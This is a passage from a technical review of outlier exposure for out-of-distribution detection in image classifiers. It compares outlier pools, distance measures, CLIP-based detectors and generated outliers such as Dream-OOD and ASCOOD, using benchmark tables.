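In one experiment from the same paper, Jiang and colleagues used ten ImageNet classes as ID data and the other 990 as the pool, then reduced the pool to a quarter of its size, roughly 317,000 images. The FPR95 of plain OE rose only from 23.8% to 26.1%. The test is not exact, because ten classes supply far fewer training images than CIFAR-100, so the run repeats its pool images less often.

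The other is the experiment by Chen and colleagues with the full Tiny Images collection, which has about 260 times as many images as the subset. Their DenseNet had an FPR95 of 49.2% on CIFAR-100, no better than the 47.1% with the subset, on the same six test sets and with the same number of passes.

The full collection and the subset come from the same source as CIFAR-100. All six test sets come from elsewhere. A network that learns to reject anything unlike a Tiny Images picture would do well on all six, and it could learn this from ImageNet-RC. The CIFAR-10 result counts against this explanation, because Chen and colleagues' switch from Tiny Images to ImageNet-RC made plain OE worse there, possibly because ImageNet contains many dogs.

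Changing the pool also changes which method looks best. NTOM and POEM select hard outliers from the pool. Share and DOS both train an extra output for outliers, but Share picks its outliers at random, while DOS clusters candidate images and takes the least outlier-like image from each cluster to keep its selection varied.

| Method | FPR95, 300K subset | FPR95, ImageNet-RC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain OE | 47.1 | 10.0 |
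| Energy method | 37.7 | 9.4 |
| Share | 39.9 | 7.6 |
| NTOM | 50.2 | 8.0 |
| POEM | 55.7 | 6.9 |
| DOS | 24.4 | 3.2 |

POEM is second best with ImageNet-RC but worst with the subset, where its accuracy also falls to 63.4%. No one could have predicted this from POEM's original results with ImageNet-RC alone. DOS is best with both pools, but it beats plain OE by 22.7 points with the subset and by only 6.8 with ImageNet-RC.

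### Places and YFCC-15M on larger images

For full-size photographs, Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-50s and used the maximum logit as the score. In their benchmark, an ImageNet-1K classifier has to flag held-out classes from ImageNet-21K, split into an easier and a harder set. Classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft have to flag held-out varieties, which are split the same way. The benchmark also includes ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, which contain ImageNet-1K classes in an altered form, such as blurred photographs or paintings. The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over the easier and harder sets for birds, cars and aircraft.

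| Test | Without OE | OE, Places | OE, YFCC-15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet held-out classes, easier | 80.28 | 82.42 | 79.37 |
| ImageNet held-out classes, harder | 75.05 | 75.58 | 72.55 |
| Birds | 83.8 | 76.5 | 72.7 |
| Cars | 88.1 | 84.9 | 77.7 |
| Aircraft | 86.6 | 83.8 | 70.4 |
| ImageNet-C | 67.92 | 61.77 | 64.12 |
| ImageNet-R | 86.71 | 80.53 | 82.01 |
| Overall, as published | 82.71 | 78.88 | 71.51 |

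OE lowers the overall score with either pool, and YFCC-15M lowers it more than Places does. The published 71.51% for YFCC-15M appears to be an error, because the ten individual scores behind it average 73.97%. The corresponding scores for Places average 79.06%. With these recomputed averages, the order of the three classifiers stays the same, but the gap between the pools shrinks from 7.4 to 5.1 points.

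Birds, cars and aircraft account for most of the loss. Zhang and colleagues had already found that plain OE with a generic pool makes classifiers slightly worse at rejecting unknown varieties, and here the harm is larger. The pools also differ most on these tasks, with YFCC-15M 13 points behind Places on aircraft. One possible reason is that YFCC-15M contains images of the known varieties, since Flickr users photograph aircraft, cars and birds, but Wang and colleagues do not count such images.

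The images in ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R show known classes, so detecting them is not OOD detection as defined here. A classifier is penalised for confidently and correctly naming a painted goldfish. Wang and colleagues recognise this tension and propose outlier-aware accuracy, which counts an accepted image as correct if the classifier names its class, and a rejected image as correct if the classifier would have misclassified it. Averaged over all thresholds, the maximum logit scored 0.658 without OE and 0.611 with OE using YFCC-15M, so OE with this pool did worse on the fairer measure too. They give no figure for Places.

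That leaves the held-out ImageNet classes as the direct test of OE on ImageNet-1K. Places raised the AUROC by 2.1 points on the easier set and 0.5 on the harder one. These gains are small, but they show that OE can help a classifier with 1,000 classes, a result the OE researchers had reportedly failed to achieve. Oddly, a pool of scenes helps detect unfamiliar objects when a much broader pool does not.

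The result for YFCC-15M depends heavily on the score. With the energy score, OE with YFCC-15M beats ordinary training on the easier set, 81.50% to 79.76%. With MSP, it does much worse than ordinary training, 68.44% to 80.16%, even though MSP is computed from the probabilities that OE trains.

### Measuring the distance between a pool and a test set

Wang and colleagues attribute these results to how close each pool is to the test images. They measure this closeness in two ways, both based on features, which are the numbers a pretrained network computes for an image before classifying it.

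Their nearest-neighbour distance scales each feature list to length one, finds the $K$ pool images closest to each test image, and averages the distances:

$$D_{\text{nn}} = \frac{1}{K\,n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d\left(z_i, a_{ik}\right).$$

Here $z_i$ is the feature list of test image $i$, $a_{ik}$ is the feature list of its $k$-th nearest pool image, and $n$ is the number of test images. For example, with $K=2$ and two test images, if the nearest pool images are at distances 0.3 and 0.5 from the first and 0.7 and 0.9 from the second, $D_{\text{nn}}$ is 0.6.

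The other measure is a kernel two-sample distance, which compares the test set and the pool as wholes. A kernel is a function that gives a high value to similar images. The distance is the average similarity within the test set, plus the average similarity within the pool, minus twice the average similarity between them. With averages of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, it is $0.6 + 0.5 - 0.8 = 0.3$. It is close to zero if both collections come from the same distribution. The kernel that Wang and colleagues use combines the similarity of the features with the similarity of the images themselves, so traces of processing can affect the distance.

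$D_{\text{nn}}$ is small if a pool contains a few good matches for every test image, no matter what else is in it, while the kernel distance also depends on all the unrelated images. Adding images to a pool can never increase $D_{\text{nn}}$, so this measure favours larger pools.

Wang and colleagues find that detection gets worse as the distance grows, by both measures and for both small and large images. They conclude that OE works best when the pool closely resembles the test outliers, and that such a pool is hard to find for realistic large-scale tasks.

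### Does closeness explain the results?

The correlation rests on only two pools for small images and two for large ones. More test sets add more distances, but some test sets are harder than others even without OE, and that difference alone can produce or hide a correlation. Measuring OE's gain over ordinary training on each test set would remove part of this problem. The pools also differ in size, source, filtering and content, so a nearer pool may do better for a reason other than its closeness.

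As further evidence, Wang and colleagues searched the ID and pool images for the nearest neighbours of individual test images. The neighbours came from the pool for Textures and Places365, but often did not for ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. However, they searched with networks already trained by OE, which trains a network to separate pool images from ID images. An outlier that such a network detects well will naturally be close to pool images. The ImageNet-C result is also unsurprising, since a blurred photograph of a known class should resemble ID images most.

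Wang and colleagues report a less favourable result in their supplement, where they fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, using OE and YFCC-15M. They took about two dozen datasets in turn as ID data and used the others as outliers. They found no clear relation between distance and detection, whether they measured distance from YFCC-15M to the outliers or to the ID data. They suggest that CLIP is a special case because it had already trained on YFCC-15M, and OE then damaged what it had learned. Even if that is right, the relation holds for only some networks.

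The training recipe can matter more than the pool. Wang and colleagues got a mean AUROC of 87.99% on CIFAR-10, scored by the maximum logit, when they trained with the 300K subset under what they call the official OE configuration. Their main recipe gave 98.58% with the same pool. This 10.6-point difference is about ten times the AUROC gap between the subset and YFCC-15M.

The contrast is even sharper on CIFAR-100. In the supplement, OE with the subset raises the mean AUROC only from 78.73% to 79.60%, and it lowers the score on LSUN-R from 79.60% to 73.10%. In *DOS*, with the same pool and the same six test collections, the mean rises from 74.3% to 90.1% and the score on LSUN-R from 74.0% to 90.8%. *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* reports 89.35% for OE with the subset on CIFAR-100, close to the *DOS* figure. Apart from the choice of features,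 the distance between the subset and LSUN-R is practically the same in both experiments, so it can't explain why the LSUN-R score rises in one and falls in the other.

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2018 that OE can help even when the pool and the test outliers are not close. The newer results are consistent with this, since a dissimilar pool can help even if a similar one helps more. YFCC-15M, for instance, raised the CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC on house numbers by more than five points, although close-ups of single digits are presumably rare on Flickr. But a very large and varied pool gave no useful gain on LSUN-R and iSUN, which shows the limit of the 2018 claim.

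Hendrycks and colleagues' warning about easy cues concerns the distance between the pool and the ID data, rather than between the pool and the test outliers. It fits the results on held-out CIFAR classes well, where only the pool from the same source as the ID data helped. To separate the two distances, a researcher could draw several pools of equal size from one collection, prepare them identically, and vary only how closely they resemble the test outliers. *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* uses this kind of design to study contamination, keeping the pool at 50,000 images while raising the share of ID images from zero to one half.

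## From 2022: pretrained models and generated outliers in place of a collected pool

Researchers downloaded and filtered every pool described so far, then showed it to the classifier. That work might no longer be necessary, because many detectors now start from a network already trained on hundreds of millions of web images, and some researchers generate outliers instead of collecting them.

### Pretraining as exposure to outliers

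CLIP consists of an image network and a text network that learned together from 400 million pairs of images and captions. Its training pulls the features of each image towards those of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To turn CLIP into an anomaly detector, Liznerski and colleagues compare each image with two phrases, such as "a photo of a ship" and "a photo of something". If the similarities are $a$ and $b$, the anomaly score is

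$$\frac{e^{100b}}{e^{100a}+e^{100b}}.$$

An image with $a = 0.27$ and $b = 0.24$ scores about 0.05, and swapping the two similarities raises the score to about 0.95. This detector needs neither outliers nor normal images.

The table gives the mean AUROC in percent on one-versus-rest benchmarks, where one class is normal and the others are anomalies. The second column is for classifiers trained from scratch to separate normal images from the pool.

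| Benchmark | From scratch, with pool | CLIP alone | CLIP fine-tuned with pool | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1 | 98.5 | 99.6 | Tiny Images without CIFAR images |
| 30 ImageNet classes | 97.7 | 99.88 | 99.90 | ImageNet-22K without ImageNet-1K |
| 200 bird species | 84.1 | 97.1 | 97.5 | ImageNet-22K |
| Textures | 73.3 | 90.2 | 94.6 | ImageNet-22K |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 86.4 | 89.0 | 94.7 | CIFAR-100 in grey |
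| MNIST (digits) | 98.4 | 59.0 | 96.0 | Handwritten letters |

CLIP alone beats the classifiers trained with an outlier pool, except on digits. Its training set is more than a thousand times the size of the 300K subset and almost certainly includes the dogs, trucks, streets and beaches that fill a generic pool. But OE trains a network to make an uncertain prediction for a picture of a beaver, while CLIP learns to match the picture with the word "beaver". If ships are the normal class, CLIP can reject the beaver picture because the picture's features fit another description better.

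In the 2018 experiments, "unseen" meant that the test images were absent from training. For CLIP, it can only mean that an object is outside the classes named for the task, since CLIP may have trained on thousands of pictures of that object with its name in the caption. A high score shows that CLIP separates familiar objects well, but not how it would handle new ones. Testing that would require categories withheld from pretraining, or objects that did not exist when the training images were collected.

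Liznerski and colleagues raise this problem. They give no ImageNet benchmark scores for detectors pretrained on ImageNet, because the comparison would be unfair, but they do give CLIP's. To justify this, they cite a check by CLIP's makers, who found that removing data that overlapped with the test tasks barely lowered average performance. CLIP's makers looked for copies of images and measured classification. Their check does not address overlap in categories, which matters more here because CLIP can learn what a beaver looks like from different photographs.

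### What OE adds to a pretrained model

Fine-tuning with a pool improved CLIP on all six benchmarks, but by very different amounts. The gains were small on the ImageNet classes and the birds, where CLIP alone was already close to the maximum score. On CIFAR-10, the score rose from 98.5% to 99.6%, which removed almost three-quarters of the wrongly ordered pairs. The largest gain, 37 points, was on digits, where CLIP alone was hardly better than guessing.

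The pool accounts for only part of CLIP's improvement, because fine-tuning also showed CLIP normal images for the first time. PANDA, which starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet, allows a closer comparison because it trains on normal images with or without a pool. Adding a pool raised its AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 96.2% to 98.9%, although the training loss also changed. So a pool can still help after pretraining, at least when there is a single normal class.

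The evidence is weaker for classifiers with many classes. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with YFCC-15M but did not report the same model's scores before OE, so the results in their supplement can't show a gain or confirm their suspicion that OE damaged CLIP's features. CLIP had already learned to match those photographs with captions, so testing a pool outside its training data would show whether any damage comes from reusing the photographs or from OE itself.

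Researchers still train CLIP on outliers. *Synthesizing Near Boundary OOD Samples for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a method that fine-tunes CLIP on images that a multimodal language model and an image generator produce together. These images are meant to look like the ID data but fall just outside its classes, and a random web pool contains such images only by chance.

How a network was pretrained also affects OOD detection. Xiong and co-workers compared two generations of ready-made ImageNet classifiers from torchvision, a widely used model library. The newer ResNet-50 was about four points more accurate than the older one, but its average AUROC for OOD detection was about 12 points lower. They then added changes to the older training recipe one at a time and traced most of the drop to label smoothing and mixup. Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class from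 1 to about 0.9 and spreads the rest over all classes. Mixup trains on blends of two images with blended labels.

Label smoothing shifts the targets for ID images slightly toward the uniform distribution, which OE uses as the target only for pool images. Both techniques lowered the largest logit more on ID images than on OOD images, which narrowed the gap that the detector relies on. Scores based on distances between features changed by at most about one point. These networks were trained only on the ID data, so the experiments did not test the value of web images, but they show that a more accurate pretrained network is not always a better starting point for detection.

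### Dream-OOD: outliers from an image generator

The 2018 experiments had found generated outliers much weaker than Tiny Images, but image generators have improved greatly since then. Du, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dream the Impossible*, introduced Dream-OOD, which uses the text-to-image generator Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion normally starts from a prompt such as "A high-quality photo of a jellyfish". Since nobody can list every possible outlier in words, Dream-OOD alters the numbers that represent a class name instead:

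1. Stable Diffusion's text encoder turns each ID class name into a vector, $T(y)$.
2. An image encoder learns to give each ID photograph a vector $z$ that points in the same direction as its class name. Its loss is
$$-\log\frac{\exp\left(T(y)\cdot z/0.1\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(T(y_j)\cdot z/0.1\right)}.$$
With two classes and products of 0.8 and 0.5, the correct class gets a probability of about 0.95.
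3. The method looks for photographs at the edge of the ID data, which are those whose $k$-th nearest neighbour is far away.
4. It adds random noise to the vector of such a photograph several times and keeps the result farthest from the ID data.
5. It puts this new vector in the prompt in place of the class name, and Stable Diffusion draws the corresponding picture.

Du and colleagues made 1,000 pictures per class, or 100,000 in total. They then trained a classifier with an additional loss that separates real ID images from generated ones by their energy. Too much noise produced pictures unrelated to the ID classes, which did not help the classifier learn a tight boundary. Du and colleagues also tried averaging the vectors of two class names, but the resulting pictures often still showed an ID class, so generated pools can contain ID contamination too.

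On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet-1K classes, Dream-OOD lowered the mean FPR95 from 48.1% with MSP to 38.8%, counting ID images as the positive class. Accuracy hardly changed. On CIFAR-100, the mean FPR95 fell from 80.2% to 40.3%.

The main comparisons by Du and colleagues include other ways to synthesise outliers, but no collected pool of real images. The closest substitute is a set of images that Stable Diffusion generated from the names of the 900 remaining ImageNet-1K classes. This variant reached an AUROC of 87.8% on ImageNet-100, compared with 92.0% for Dream-OOD and 90.0% for MSP. Real photographs of those classes might have done much better, so the result is evidence that Dream-OOD beats ordinary prompts, but not that it beats a collected pool.

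The OE results in *DOS* allow a rough comparison with a real pool on CIFAR-100. On the same five test collections (with the cropped version of LSUN), plain OE has a mean FPR95 of about 47% with the 300K subset and 12% with ImageNet-RC. Dream-OOD's 40.3% falls between them, but its lead over the subset comes from iSUN, where its FPR95 is only 1.1%. Without iSUN, Dream-OOD averages 50.1% and OE with the subset 47.1%. Stable Diffusion's images have to be shrunk to fit a CIFAR classifier, and traces of resizing could explain the iSUN score, as they could for ImageNet-RC. The two papers use different networks and training losses, so small differences mean little.

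### ASCOOD: outliers from the ID images

ASCOOD, the method that Regmi presented in 2026, makes its outliers by damaging the ID images. For each training image, the network computes how strongly each pixel value affects the logit of the correct class. This gives a gradient $G$ with one number per pixel value. ASCOOD keeps the largest numbers, often the top 10%, sets the rest to zero and forms

$$x' = x + \alpha G.$$

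With a large enough $\alpha$, the change destroys the object and leaves most of the background intact. Small steps in this direction also raise the logit of the correct class, so the network may remain confident about an image that no longer shows the object. Training then pushes the network's prediction on $x'$ towards uniform, as OE does for a pool image. A variant shuffles the important pixels instead. Early in training the gradient is unreliable, so some of the generated outliers may still show the object.

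ASCOOD also changes the classifier by standardising each image's features to a mean of zero and a fixed spread. This gives every feature vector the same length, so an image cannot get a high confidence just because its features are unusually large.

*Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection* (Regmi, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, compared ASCOOD with Dream-OOD on ImageNet-100. ASCOOD had the lower mean FPR95, at 23.1% against 36.0%. Nearly all of the difference came from textures, where ASCOOD scored 25.2% and Dream-OOD 60.7%. On the other two test sets, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, they averaged 22.1% and 23.6%. On the harder SSB-hard images, their AUROCs were 83.9% and 83.3%. For unfamiliar objects, the damaged training photographs used by ASCOOD worked about as well as the 100,000 new images generated for Dream-OOD.

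In the supplement to the 2026 paper, Regmi compares ASCOOD with OE trained from scratch using a real pool, Tiny ImageNet. Both were tested on the same images. The table gives FPR95 in percent, with OOD images as the positive class.

| OOD test set | CIFAR-10, MSP | CIFAR-10, OE | CIFAR-10, ASCOOD | CIFAR-100, OE | CIFAR-100, ASCOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 23.6 | 33.3 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 6.8 |
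| SVHN | 25.8 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 40.8 | 33.5 |
| iSUN | 22.9 | 38.0 | 0.9 | 50.9 | 1.9 |
| Textures | 35.0 | 10.7 | 10.9 | 56.1 | 53.1 |
| Places365 | 42.5 | 12.8 | 18.5 | 66.1 | 54.3 |
| Mean | 29.9 | 19.5 | 7.7 | 46.8 | 29.9 |

ASCOOD has a better mean than OE on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, OE with its real pool did better on SVHN, textures and Places365, but worse on handwritten digits and iSUN, where it was also worse than MSP. On CIFAR-100, ASCOOD did better on every test set, though iSUN accounts for more than half of its total advantage. ASCOOD might do so well on iSUN because shuffling pixels creates abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, as some resizing routines do.

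The quality of the pool is also unclear. Regmi says that using Tiny ImageNet is consistent with OpenOOD v1.5, but that benchmark uses the filtered TIN-597. If Regmi used the unfiltered collection, its objects from CIFAR classes would have hurt OE's performance, as they did in the earlier benchmarks.

ASCOOD also differs from the OE baseline in standardising its features. When Regmi replaced the shuffled pixels with simple random noise, ASCOOD still reached an FPR95 of 8.6% on CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and colleagues had found in 2018 that noisy ID images were useless as outliers, so much of ASCOOD's success may come from the rest of the method. Training the same standardised network on real pool images would separate the effect of the outliers from that of the rest of the method.

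The method of making outliers also varies with the dataset. The reported CIFAR results use pixel shuffling, with the settings that performed best on the same test images. On CIFAR-100, the gradient method's best FPR95 was 39.2%, compared with 29.9% for pixel shuffling, which is still better than OE in this experiment.

To detect unknown varieties of aircraft and cars, Regmi used SUN, a collection of scene images, as the outlier pool. For aircraft, the AUROC was 82.9% with OE, 83.5% with MixOE and 89.8% with ASCOOD. The gap was smaller for cars, where MixOE reached 90.2% and ASCOOD 91.9%. Scene images provide little information about aircraft, so a pool limited to them is a weak baseline. None of these comparisons uses the 300K subset, ImageNet-21K or YFCC-15M.

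### The collections behind the generated images

Dream-OOD's outliers depend on web images, even though the researcher who runs it downloads no pool. It generates them with Stable Diffusion, which was trained on the scraped collection LAION-5B and uses a text encoder from CLIP. Du and colleagues describe Dream-OOD as needing only the ID data and its class names, which leaves out the data used to train the generator.

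Generating the outliers makes some problems easier to manage. A person can look at 100,000 generated images in about 28 hours at one second each, delete the offensive ones and share the rest as a fixed file. But checking the images doesn't help people whose photographs were used to train the generator without their consent.

Overlap with the test sets is harder to check when the outliers are generated. A picture generated from a noisy vector has no category name, so a researcher can't apply OpenOOD's rule by comparing lists of names and has to look at the pictures instead. Even if none of them shows a test category, the generator may have been trained on photographs of that category, or on the test photographs themselves.

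In their main experiments, Du and colleagues measure detection and accuracy. They do not measure objectionable content, consent or the share of their outliers that overlaps with the test data. In their broader impact statement, they report no legal violation but do not discuss the people in LAION's images. The closest measurement is the check for overlapping data in CLIP's pretraining, which concerns a different model and task.

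ASCOOD avoids a second image collection if the network starts from random weights. Starting from pretrained weights, as Zhang and colleagues did for birds and cars, would make it depend on outside images again. ASCOOD also needs a few real outliers for tuning, because Regmi chose the scoring rule's settings using OpenOOD's validation outliers. Any problems in the ID data also carry over to the generated outliers. For example, an ASCOOD outlier for CIFAR-100 can be a damaged photograph of a woman or a child who never agreed to be in the dataset.
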